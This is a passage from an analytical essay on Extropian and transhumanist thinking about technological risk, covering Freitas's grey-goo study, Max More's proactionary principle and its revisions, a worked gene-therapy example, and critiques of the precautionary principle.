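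Freitas's first recommendation was an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that replicate and forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations and also biological research, which had its own guidelines. He thought safer designs were already available, such as Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which the machines depend on instructions sent from outside. He also recommended satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, a long research programme on defences and, in time, direct sampling of land, sea and air. He estimated that inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring machines.

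Freitas quantified the worst case and recommended a ban and global surveillance, which is good evidence that people in this circle could think about catastrophe. But the ban was easy to support, because nobody in 2000 could build such a machine and hardly any of the benefits Extropians hoped for depended on one. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argued, much as More had, that trying to block nanotechnology as a whole would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mainly hold back defensive work by responsible groups. This is consistent with Freitas's earlier position, since the ban he recommended covered only one kind of machine.

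Subscribers to the Extropians' list had mixed reactions to the study. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, but had "a number of concerns". Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version, defended the calculations. Another subscriber thought the study began too late, because long before anyone could release a swarm, nanotechnology would give armies better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons, and humanity would have to get through that period first. Even if Freitas was right in every detail, the subscriber wrote, it did not follow that there was "a safe path to nanotechnology". Joy was not reassured either, and Freitas and Merkle report that he objected to Freitas's defences later that year.

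### Two lectures in Vermont

On 20 July 2005, about a year after he drafted the proactionary principle, More lectured on nanotechnology policy at a workshop in Lincoln, Vermont. In the published version, More (2006) accepts that the risks range from minor to "huge world-eating problems". He says evolution equipped people to learn from specific events and repeated attacks, but they are bad at thinking about "black swans", events that might happen once in a million years. He lists 18 biases, including overconfidence and groupthink.

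More's account of the brain gives strong reasons to worry that people will underestimate a disaster that has never happened, but he used it mainly to criticise regulators. He argued that they are too cautious because they may lose their jobs for approving a harmful drug, such as thalidomide, but hear nothing more about a good drug they block. He added that people find catastrophes exciting and pay them too much attention. Both points are plausible for disasters that people remember or can easily picture, and thalidomide frightened regulators because it had happened. More did not discuss the possibility that people would underestimate unprecedented dangers.

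He also offered what he called an amusing parallel with human brains. They are dangerous, hidden inside skulls and able to copy themselves through reproduction, he said, yet nobody wants to regulate them as some would regulate nanotechnology. But a brain takes about twenty years to make and educate, and Joy was worried about machines that copy themselves in minutes.

More called Joy's proposed inspections "terrifying". In the full lecture in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, he argues that regulation would do little about terrorists, because they would not submit their devices for official approval. He suggests industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards and pressure from ethical investors instead, but terrorists would ignore these too. His best suggestion is that organisations appoint someone to argue against every major decision. Organisations that did this honestly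 would hear the case for stopping, which is easy to miss when following the advice in his essay on optimism.

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur who had helped start the satellite radio industry, spoke at the same workshop about self-replicating machines. She began by asking when some people may expose others to a risk, a question that More's Principles had left open. Rothblatt (2006), in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, sets three conditions for any technology that could affect the whole world. The technology should benefit the worst-off most, everyone at risk should consent directly or through representatives, and there should be a way to check that people keep to the agreement.

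Rothblatt proposed a treaty organisation called IntelRep, modelled on the one that ran the world's communications satellites. It would have the exclusive right to make self-replicators. Member countries would own shares, accept inspections and prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly. Three laboratories on different continents would compete with one another. She suggested that the Extropy Institute help to draft the treaty. Under a simple rule of consent, any one person could veto a project. The treaty avoids this problem because governments consent on behalf of their citizens. But Rothblatt wanted it to take effect after only a few signatures, so people in every other country would face the risk without having agreed to it.

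Rothblatt's plan was less cautious than the Foresight Institute's guidelines, which prohibited self-replication outside a controlled environment. She would allow it in the open for purposes such as disaster relief, if those affected agreed, and she wanted profits to give the managers a reason to take risks. Kurzweil liked the proposal and said that people would eventually need self-replicating defences against self-replicating attackers. He added that a hostile program could turn such defences into "a self-destroyer". Joy had made the same objection to Drexler's shield five years earlier and concluded that nobody should build such defences. Kurzweil concluded that they should be in responsible hands.

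### Where existential-risk research came from

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, points out that futurists had warned of these dangers for decades before Joy's essay brought them to the attention of many watchdog groups. The physicist Freeman Dyson discussed self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, and Drexler described the grey-goo problem in 1986. Leslie's book on human extinction came out in 1996 and was not influenced by the Extropians.

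Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to turn such warnings into a field of research. In 2002, four years after More thanked him for comments on the Extropian Principles, he published "Existential Risks" in a transhumanist journal. He defined the term, sorted the possible disasters into types, and wrote that it would be a mistake to put the total risk below 25 per cent. He thanked Freitas and Robin Hanson, among others, for comments. Freitas had himself thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by then was arguing on the Extropians' list about how to make a superintelligence friendly. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he was joined by Anders Sandberg, who had also helped write the Transhumanist Declaration.

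Bostrom's advice in 2002 lay between Joy's and More's. Like More, he doubted that anyone could stop a technology with great commercial potential. But he thought governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect people. More, by contrast, wanted faster work on all technologies, including defences.

### One ideology or a break with it?

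Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think that the differences within this circle matter much less than what its members share. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism (a movement for doing the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (a movement for giving great weight to the distant future). Their paper, introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argues that these beliefs descend from Anglo-American eugenics and motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task. On this view, talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps the people building it avoid responsibility for harm they are already causing.

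Much of the evidence for continuity is strong. The same people appear in the acknowledgements, conferences and mailing lists of several of these movements. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk included not only extinction but also humanity surviving without ever becoming posthuman, for example because technological progress had permanently halted. By that definition, Joy's relinquishment could be an existential catastrophe if it succeeded. Bostrom also listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, an old worry of the eugenicists, although he thought it unlikely to matter because genetic engineering would come first. Yudkowsky first responded to the danger of extinction by trying to build AI sooner.

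Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the bundle "loosely connected" and asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". The label is a poor predictor of how someone will respond to a warning. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and More all belong in the bundle, but More answered Joy by calling for faster development, Bostrom wanted to put safety before speed, and Yudkowsky, who talked about extinction the most, ended up arguing that nobody should build superintelligence at all. His position would be hard to explain if talk of extinction served only to justify building it.

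Gebru and Torres can reply that Yudkowsky still hopes for a transhumanist future and wants to reach it more safely. This is true, and it shows that the break was over risk and policy, while many of the hopes remained. Their claim about ancestry is also separate from whether the warnings are correct. A person can inherit a fear of extinction from a movement with ugly roots and still be right about the danger, just as More could be right that Joy's ban would fail even though he disliked it for other reasons.

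## What does the proactionary principle require?

The proactionary principle allows restrictions on a technology but requires the people who want them to justify them, and it lists what they should weigh. In 2000 Max More argued against one proposal, Bill Joy's. In 2004 he tried to write a general procedure that a regulator could apply to a pesticide, a drug or a new crop.

### The Vital Progress Summit

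The principle grew out of a dispute about medicine. *Beyond Therapy*, the October 2003 report from President Bush's bioethics council, was sceptical of using biotechnology to enhance healthy people and extend their lives. On 14 February 2004, the day before its online summit opened, the Extropy Institute (2004) announced plans for a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle. The organisers had therefore settled on the conclusion and most of the name before the discussion began.

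The Extropy Institute listed 13 keynote participants, including the ageing researchers Aubrey de Grey and Roy Walford. These participants wrote statements, a second group debated the statements, and anyone else could comment. More then drew on the statements and the discussion to write the principle. It was public by mid-May, when the longevity website Fight Aging! recommended it as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies.

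The proactionary principle was not aimed at artificial intelligence, although Kurzweil (2004), a keynote participant, called "unfriendly" AI "the most daunting challenge of all" in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*. He also warned that an ordinary college laboratory could already make germs more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he wanted society to give its highest priority to defensive technologies. Little of this appeared in More's first version of the principle, whose examples are pesticides, chlorine, genetically modified food and a chemical for apples. More later said, however, that the principle applied to every complex decision about technology.

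### The seven factors of 2004

More published version 1.0 of the principle as a draft for public comment. It consists of a short statement, seven factors that explain it in detail, and six objections to the precautionary principle.

The first factor is the burden of proof. Max More argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity and that the burden "therefore" belongs to those who propose restrictions. This inference needs another step, because a surgeon's freedom to operate is also valuable, yet hospitals ask surgeons to prove their competence first. He also does not say how strong the proof must be, which matters a good deal.

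The principle also requires people to judge risk by "available science, not popular perception" and to allow for common biases in reasoning. A minister could not ban a food additive just because voters feared it. But there is usually little science about a new technology, and the burden of proof then favours the innovator.

The third factor gives known and proven threats to health and the environment precedence over hypothetical ones. For example, a health department with a limited budget would clean up a contaminated well before investigating a chemical that might conceivably be harmful, though it could still investigate the chemical later.

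The fourth factor requires decision makers to treat natural and technological risks equally, so a plant's poison is not presumed safer than a synthetic one. In his Vermont lecture, More (2006) complained that genetically engineered crops receive far more scrutiny than traditional ones, although some natural fertilisers also cause harmful run-off. The same factor requires decision makers to account fully for a technology's benefits. More conceded in the lecture that nobody can do this completely, because nobody can foresee every benefit. An advocate can therefore always add unknown future benefits to the comparison, and the factor does not require them to add unknown future harms.

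The fifth factor covers lost opportunities and substitutes. If a government bans a pesticide, farmers may lose part of the harvest or switch to something worse, and the government should include both in its estimate. According to the economics site Econlib (2007), an appreciation of opportunity cost underlay More's whole discussion.

The sixth is about proportionality and has three stages. Authorities should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and significantly severe, which is a problem when the harm is extinction but its probability is small. If the activity also has benefits, they should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Any restriction they then impose should be no larger than the probable effects warrant. Stephen Gordon, a reader of Fight Aging!, compared More's approach with a formula that the American judge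 Learned Hand devised for negligence cases in 1947. Under the formula, it is reasonable to accept a risk if preventing the harm costs more than its probability multiplied by the loss. Gordon added that the formula only provides a framework, since people disagree about the numbers to put into it.

The last factor sets priorities for choosing among restrictions. Risks to "human and other intelligent life" come before risks to other species, threats to health before threats to the environment alone (within reasonable limits), and immediate threats before distant ones. More also recommends the measure with the highest expected value, "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats" and to irreversible effects over temporary ones.

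That last instruction can contradict itself. Suppose one measure would prevent 50 certain deaths and another would remove a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths. The second has the higher expected value, at 100 lives saved rather than 50, but the first addresses the more certain threat. Expected value already accounts for probability, so also giving priority to certain threats counts certainty twice. A commenter at Econlib suggested adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) because the list might otherwise mislead people dangerously. With that addition, certainty would only break ties.

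### How More revised it

More kept working on the text for several years, and the later versions ask for considerably more than the first.

| | Version 1.0 (2004) | July 2005 | November 2005 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clauses | 7 | 10, announced as 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Burden of proof | On those who propose restrictions | Same | Same | Same |
| Known threats before hypothetical ones | Separate clause | Separate clause | Item in the priority list | Item in the priority list |
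| Structured forecasting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input from affected parties | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, or from their representatives |
| People make their own trade-offs | No | No | Yes | Yes, if reasonable and informed |
| Scheduled review | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, soon enough to correct mistakes |
| Humans before other species | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the version of 29 July 2005, More listed ten component principles, although he had said there would be nine. He also rewrote the opening statement. In 2004 his imperatives applied "when restrictive measures are proposed", so they gave duties only to regulators and critics. The new statement applied to everyone deciding "whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies", which gave inventors responsibilities too. He also replaced the instruction to "protect" the freedom to innovate with one to give it "a high priority", which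 allows something else to outrank it.

The new clause on objectivity is the most demanding. It requires an explicit, fully disclosed forecasting procedure, disinterested experts, a devil's advocate who argues against the favoured view, and audits by review panels. A company that followed it would have to pay someone to make the best case against its own product. However, More did not name anyone to choose the experts or enforce the procedure, so a company could ignore the clause without penalty.

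On 8 November, More sent the mailing list an "almost-final" version and asked for comments. It was to be the centre of a book he was halfway through writing. It still had ten clauses, but he had added one on respecting people's different values and letting them make their own trade-offs, and had moved the preference for known threats into the list of priorities.

The move narrowed that preference. As a separate clause, the preference for dealing with known threats before hypothetical ones had applied to every decision. In the list, it applies only to choices among measures against unwanted side effects, and it is one of five considerations, along with the preference for preventing irreversible harm. The new version still ranks known risks above hypothetical ones, but other considerations can now more easily outweigh that ranking. More gave no reason for the move in his message. The two clauses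 overlapped, so he may only have been removing the repetition.

More (2008), in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, added some short mottoes, including "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." More usefully, he asked that restrictions be as narrow as possible while remaining effective. He also improved the 2005 clause on review, which had told decision makers to revisit a decision once conditions might have changed significantly. That could leave a mistake in place for years, so he added that they must revisit it soon enough to take "effective and affordable corrective action". The clause covers approvals as well as bans, so an innovator can later lose an approval.

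In a 2013 book chapter, More reduced the ten clauses to five and moved the burden of proof into a preamble. By then he had said that the exact wording mattered less than the ideas. He kept the burden of proof throughout, which makes it hard to accept his claim in the Vermont lecture (More, 2006) that the principle was "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". If the innovator wins by default when the evidence is inconclusive, the procedure favours innovation, which More could defend as the right default but not as a neutral one.

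### A gene therapy under the principle

Suppose doctors diagnose 500 children a year with a deadly inherited disease of the immune system. Of these, 100 have a matching bone-marrow donor, and a transplant saves 95 per cent of them. The other 400 can have only a poorly matched transplant, and 30 per cent of them die. A new gene therapy uses a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's cells, and it would save 95 per cent of either group. But the virus has caused leukaemia in some mice, and experts think there is a 40 per cent chance it can cause it in children. If it can, 10 per cent of the treated children will develop leukaemia and half of those will die.

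For the 400 children without a good donor, the therapy would reduce deaths from 120 a year to 20. The expected number of leukaemia deaths is 400 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 8. A ban would therefore save 8 lives but lose 100, so it fails the test of proportionality. Under the clause on equal treatment, the regulator can't give the 8 deaths extra weight merely because a technology caused them. The disease is also a known threat, while the leukaemia is still hypothetical.

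The discount for adaptability further weakens the case for a ban. If regular blood tests catch leukaemia early enough that only one in five patients who develop it dies, the expected number of deaths falls from 8 to about 3. So the regulator should approve the therapy for these children and might well make the blood tests a condition of approval.

For the 100 children with a matching donor, however, the therapy would save no more lives than a transplant, and it would cause an expected two deaths from leukaemia, or about one with the blood tests. The regulator can justify reserving the therapy for children without a matching donor, since this prevents some deaths and causes none. The restriction is also narrow, in line with the 2008 version of the principle. Max More gives a similar example of a drug that causes birth defects but may be very good for people who aren't pregnant.

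Under the review clause, the regulator would set a date to reassess the rule, perhaps in two years. If several children had developed leukaemia by then, the threat would no longer be hypothetical and a tighter restriction might pass the test. If none had, the regulator might relax the rule.

This result depends on what the regulator has to prove. If the regulator must show that the virus probably causes leukaemia in children, a 40 per cent chance is too low to justify even the narrow restriction. If the regulator only has to show that the restriction would probably do more good than harm, the restriction is justified. More never chooses between these standards. The second fits the rest of his text better, because he wants measures in proportion to the probability of harm, and under the first a 40 per cent probability would justify no restriction at all. On that reading the principle is fairly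 moderate, at least where experts are willing to estimate the risk. If they are not, the burden of proof decides the case, as it did with the heart drug.

The answer would also change if the same therapy treated a mild skin complaint, because a ban would prevent several deaths and cause none. Even then, the clause on trade-offs might let informed adults take the risk, though small children cannot make that choice.

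The philosophers Holbrook and Briggle (2013) argue in *Knowing and acting* that neither the proactionary nor the precautionary principle can work as a decision procedure, because turning a principle into a specific rule always takes judgment. An environmentalist and an investor can both claim to be preventing the worst outcome of drilling for gas, if one means pollution and the other means a poor return. The gene therapy also requires judgment, since somebody has to decide whether a 4 per cent chance of leukaemia is "significant".

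Holbrook and Briggle also conclude that the two principles differ only in degree. More does not want anyone to act in total ignorance, so the dispute is about how much to find out first. They extend his image of letting a thousand flowers bloom by saying that people inspect the seeds before planting under the precautionary principle, and inspect the flowers under the proactionary principle. Their conclusion is right for cases like the gene therapy, where a supporter of the weak precautionary principle could easily support the same restriction. It is less convincing for cases like the heart drug, where the two principles lead to opposite decisions.

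### Kevin Kelly and continual monitoring

Kevin Kelly, who helped found *Wired* magazine and spoke at the Extropians' 1997 conference, published a shorter version, *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, on his website The Technium. He says he simplified More's philosophy so much that More "may not recognize it". His five rules are to anticipate effects, assess technologies continuously, rank risks (including natural ones), compensate for harm quickly, and redirect harmful technologies instead of banning them.

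Kelly is mainly concerned with effects that appear only once a technology is common. People worried at first that car engines would explode or that brakes would fail. The greater damage came from the exhaust of millions of cars, deaths on fast roads, and long commutes. A trial of a few cars could not have revealed these harms. Kelly concludes that people should try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists. He does not think anyone can ever declare a technology "proven safe", because the conditions in which people use it change. Aspirin is the same chemical as it was a century ago, but people now live longer and take it alongside other drugs.

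A simple calculation supports his case for monitoring. Suppose the gene therapy causes leukaemia in one patient in 200. A trial with 40 children has an 82 per cent chance of showing no cases. After doctors have treated 400, the chance of having seen none falls to 13 per cent. But monitoring finds a harm only after somebody has suffered it, and works well only if the harm appears soon. If the leukaemia took 15 years to develop, doctors treating 400 children a year would have treated 6,000 before the first warning.

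Kelly is more hostile to bans than More is. He holds that banning a technology does not work because it just moves to another place or another use. He would instead redirect DDT, for example, from spraying crops to protecting households against malaria. That seems a sensible use, but somebody would first have to stop farmers from spraying it, so redirection may need a partial ban. In his book *What Technology Wants*, he argued that humanity as a whole cannot do what the Amish do and wait 50 to 100 years to see how things turn out for others.

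More seems to have borrowed from Kelly in return. His 2013 chapter has five components, which he calls "Pro-Actions", as Kelly had. He recommends tracking drugs and software after their release, and suggests treating their daily use as a continuing large-scale experiment, another of Kelly's ideas. He also makes restitution part of a component, whereas in 2004 he stated his preference for "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition" only in the commentary, outside the seven factors.

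### Steve Fuller and shared risk

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, moved the principle to the political left. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) complains that the welfare state protects people from threats when it should also help them seize opportunities. He says that society currently permits only entrepreneurs to take large risks, and he wants the state to spread the habit of risk-taking to everyone.

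Fuller argues that people today owe a debt to their ancestors, whose risky and often violent experiments made modern life possible. He thinks they should repay it by taking comparable risks, while monitoring the results and compensating those harmed better than their ancestors did. He imagines humanity as an experienced gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably". The debt is a doubtful reason to take more risks. Many of the people harmed in those experiments never agreed to take part, and someone who benefited from their suffering might decide to repay it by sparing others the same treatment. Fuller also does not explain how a gambler who keeps raising the stakes can keep every loss affordable.

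Fuller is less firm about whether individuals have a duty to take part in research. In an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, he describes the social policy scholar Richard Titmuss's view that citizens ought to serve as research subjects, much as they give blood, because they have benefited from earlier research. But he recognises that Nazi experiments discredited this duty, and that a drug company would now be most likely to profit from it. He therefore suggests a right to participate, an idea he credits to the bioethicist Sarah Chan. He places the duty to take risks more on society as a whole than on any particular patient.

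Fuller's version relies heavily on compensation. In *A Response to Michael Crow*, Fuller (2015) wants the law to favour compensation over prohibition, even for the worst outcomes of adventurous research. More's sixth factor, by contrast, allows restriction when a harm is severe and probable enough. Fuller does leave some room for bans. He accepts precaution as a "side constraint" on innovation in the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, provided that those who want to enforce it bear the burden of proof in each case.

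Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska also propose "hedgenetics", in which people who share a genetic trait organise themselves and hold property rights in their genes. In the gene-therapy case, affected families could negotiate with the researchers as a group, and a common fund could support any child who developed leukaemia. This is fairer than leaving each family to bear its own loss. However, money doesn't help a child who has died, and promising to pay doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

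In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith think it is worthwhile to try to make the benefits of enhancement fairer, but they doubt the means. They point out that people have very unequal access to the information needed to make good decisions about science. They also ask why a group should claim its genes as intellectual property if it means to put them straight into the public domain.

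Elsewhere, Fuller makes a concrete proposal that is very different from a welfare state. Ships carrying laboratories would float just outside a country's territorial waters, and vetted volunteers would contract privately to take part in experiments too risky for the authorities on land to approve. Fuller insists that the researchers publish every result, good or bad. He does not say who would compensate a volunteer if the company that owned the ship went bankrupt.

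## Are More's objections to the precautionary principle sound?

Max More based his case for the proactionary principle partly on six objections he made to the precautionary principle in 2004. He said that its supporters assume the worst case, neglect established dangers, treat regulation as harmless, ignore the benefits of technology and unfairly make innovators prove safety, and that the principle conflicts with the common law's approach to harm. He added that every version of it was inadequate. Several of these objections are good, but most concern the strong form of the principle or careless use of it.

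### Which version is he attacking?

Most of the objections do not apply to the weak form in the Rio Declaration, which is limited to serious threats and cost-effective measures. As Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) point out in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an argument for delay and does not tell governments to do anything in particular. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar and one of the best-known critics of the strong form, thinks the weak form is a truism but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

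Official policy in Europe was also milder than More suggests. In February 2000 the European Commission issued guidelines that Sunstein calls generally quite sensible. Under them, officials should start from a scientific evaluation of the possible harm, keep measures proportionate, and examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. More does not mention these guidelines. He could answer that European governments were much stricter than this about genetically modified food, but that would be a complaint about how governments behave, whereas he claimed to have found a fault in every version of the principle.

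More's "alternative formulation", under which society would permit no new technology until science had proved it harmless, resembles some real positions but exaggerates them. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a United States Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where there is a risk of significant damage and the science is uncertain, activities should not go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". A European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity. Both statements apply only where somebody has identified a significant threat, whereas More's formulation covers every new technology and any harm at all. Sandin and colleagues looked for an authoritative version of the precautionary principle that requires precaution without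 any evidence of a hazard, and found none.

### Does precaution mean assuming the worst?

More complains that supporters of precaution imagine the worst a new technology could do but assume that going without it won't lead to disaster. Sandin and colleagues illustrate the first half of the complaint with an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, which has a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of giving a person cancer over a lifetime. Cancer is serious and people can do without the colouring, so a rule that considers only the worst case would ban it. The ban would be absurd, since the colouring would probably never harm anyone.

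Defenders of precaution can respond by specifying how much evidence of a hazard must exist before anyone acts, or by ignoring risks below some very low probability, which lawyers call a *de minimis* rule. The philosopher Hopster writes that imagined disasters should reach a minimum level of plausibility, and notes that Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". Nobody has found an uncontroversial way to set the level, but courts and regulators already work with phrases as vague as "reasonable suspicion".

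In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked when it is right to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is much too cautious as a general rule, as an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows. One option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is more than 5. But if there is a 99 per cent chance of things going well, the second is worth 14.9 on average and the first only 6.99.

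Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results;
- those results are realistic possibilities.

His everyday example is buying insurance. Someone who insures a house is planning for the worst case, and More would hardly call that irrational.

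An Extropian would object to the condition about gains. More thought that new technology might end ageing, so he cared enormously about what people could gain beyond a safe minimum, and Gardiner's rule would rarely have required him to hold back. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, raises a related difficulty. When a precaution costs very little and certainly prevents a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule recommends it, so such cases do not show what to do when the precaution is expensive. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a middle course, which gives bad outcomes extra weight without considering only them. Many people already do this. Sunstein reports that most would accept a certain loss of $20 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

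More's objection is therefore sound against a rule triggered by any imaginable disaster, but weak if the rule requires a certain level of evidence first. His other objection, that people forget the dangers of going without a technology, is more serious.

### What caution costs

More says that concern about hypothetical risks takes money and attention from proven ones. Sandin and colleagues quote the same argument from Elizabeth Whelan of the American Council on Science and Health, who was also More's source on chlorine. The argument is right about a health department with a fixed budget. It is less convincing when a regulator makes a chemical company pay for its own safety tests, because that money would not otherwise have gone to vaccines or clean water. The argument also assumes that people can tell early on which risks are merely hypothetical, but asbestos was suspected of being dangerous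 for decades before the danger was proven.

His next objection is that precautions can themselves do harm, and the record supports him. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Scientists advised President Gerald Ford that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and he decided to vaccinate the whole country. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that about 40 million people received the vaccine and the epidemic never came. It puts the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease, at one in 100,000 to 200,000 among those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else.

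Sunstein turns this kind of case into an argument against the strong form as a whole. If a possible risk is enough to forbid something, the principle also forbids the precaution, which carries a possible risk of its own. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may cause small water companies to close, and their customers may then dig wells whose water contains more arsenic. Sunstein concludes that the strong form gives no guidance, because it forbids both action and inaction.

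This conclusion is more damaging than More's and also conflicts with it. More thought the principle was biased against technology. If Sunstein is right, the wording has no such bias, and someone could use it to demand faster approval of medicines. The bias comes from people who apply it to some risks and overlook others. Sunstein says this happens because people feel losses more keenly than missed gains, believe nature is benign, and focus on whichever danger comes easily to mind. Applying the principle consistently might be enough to correct the bias.

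Sandin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle should be applied to precautions as well, and that any decision rule gives bad advice when people leave out some of the consequences. Steel thinks this reply is inadequate because the principle could still recommend both for and against the same measure even when people consider all the consequences. Requiring a minimum level of evidence does not prevent this, because the evidence of danger on both sides may exceed it.

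Steel's solution defines proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat, by two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the least costly precaution that passes this test.

The swine flu case shows how the requirements work. A rule against anything that might kill someone fails the test of consistency, because it forbids both waiting for the flu and giving the vaccine. A narrower rule might require governments to act when there is scientific evidence of a threat to tens of thousands of lives. In early 1976 there was such evidence about the flu, because earlier new strains had led to major epidemics, but not about the vaccine, so the narrower rule would have justified some action. Efficiency would then have required seriously considering cheaper measures.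 One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take too long, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

If the evidence for a catastrophe is equally good on both sides, Steel's method may leave no version of the principle that passes the test of consistency, and people will need some other way to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Sunstein that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom so evenly balanced, and calls his target a straw man. That is too harsh, given the statements Sunstein quotes from real campaigners, but Steel's version does avoid the paralysis. Martin Peterson, who co-wrote the 2002 defence, was not persuaded that the principle could be repaired, and later published an article called *The precautionary principle should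 not be used as a basis for decision-making*.

More also objects that precaution ignores benefits, and the case of food irradiation supports him. Radiation kills bacteria and insects in food. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food treated with moderate doses was safe, and the United States Department of Agriculture later estimated that the benefits would be more than twice the costs. American regulators had approved hardly any uses since the late 1960s. Some writers also leave out benefits altogether. In Cato Unbound's *Precautionary Principle, Red in Tooth and Claw*, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey complained that the bioethicist Daniel Callahan wanted precaution about life extension but said nothing of the suffering that ageing causes.

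More adds that people fear synthetic chemicals and overlook natural ones. He cites the Berkeley biochemist Bruce Ames (More places him at UCLA), who estimated that plants themselves produce 99.99 per cent, by weight, of the pesticides that Americans eat. It follows that a chemical is not dangerous just because a factory made it. New chemicals may still need special attention, however, because a regulator can decide whether to allow a new pesticide but cannot remove the natural ones from cabbage. The objection works against anyone who ignores benefits, but the European guidelines already required officials to count them.

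Examples of excessive precaution are less common than More's essay suggests. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific literature. They agreed with the critics on only four: swine flu, food irradiation, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and an American decision to plant extra corn because of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. In most of the rest, no regulator had acted or the critics had considered only some of the risks.

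The total of four false alarms is probably too low. Hansen and Tickner required strong evidence of no danger, so some of the unsettled cases may turn out to be false alarms. One unsettled case was the fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no such link. Their method also could not detect inventions that people abandoned because approval looked too difficult, which is the loss that worried More most. But they showed that many of the standard examples do not stand up to checking.

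### Alar, chlorine and leaded petrol

Neither of More's two examples is among the four. One is Alar, a chemical that kept apples on the tree longer and made them redder. More says it left the market in 1989 after "misinformed public clamor" about whether it caused cancer. The public did panic. On 26 February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an environmental group's estimate that Alar might give cancer to as many as one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. Some schools stopped serving apples, and growers lost a lot of money.

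But the suspicion came from laboratory evidence. Heating Alar-treated apples to make juice or sauce turns some of the Alar into UDMH, a compound that caused tumours in mice. Several weeks before the broadcast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced that it intended to ban Alar on food. Its risk estimate, about 45 cancers per million people over a lifetime, was much lower than the environmental group's. The manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling Alar for food use that June, before the EPA had completed the ban. The agency later reduced its estimate further but still classed UDMH as a probable human carcinogen.

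More is right that the public greatly overestimated the danger. But a company withdrew the product after its customers became frightened, and the agency was following its usual procedure for a chemical that causes tumours in animals. Nobody needed to invoke the precautionary principle, so the case is poor evidence about it, though it does show how badly people can judge a small risk.

The chlorine example is weaker. More quotes Whelan's statement that people had used the principle to ban "a health-enhancing chemical like chlorine", but no government has banned chlorine, and cities all over the world still disinfect their water with it. Greenpeace campaigned against industrial chlorine chemistry, and in 1992 a joint commission of the United States and Canada recommended phasing out chlorine as an industrial raw material, but neither country did so. Governments have banned particular chlorine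 compounds, such as DDT for use as a farm insecticide, after finding evidence of harm.

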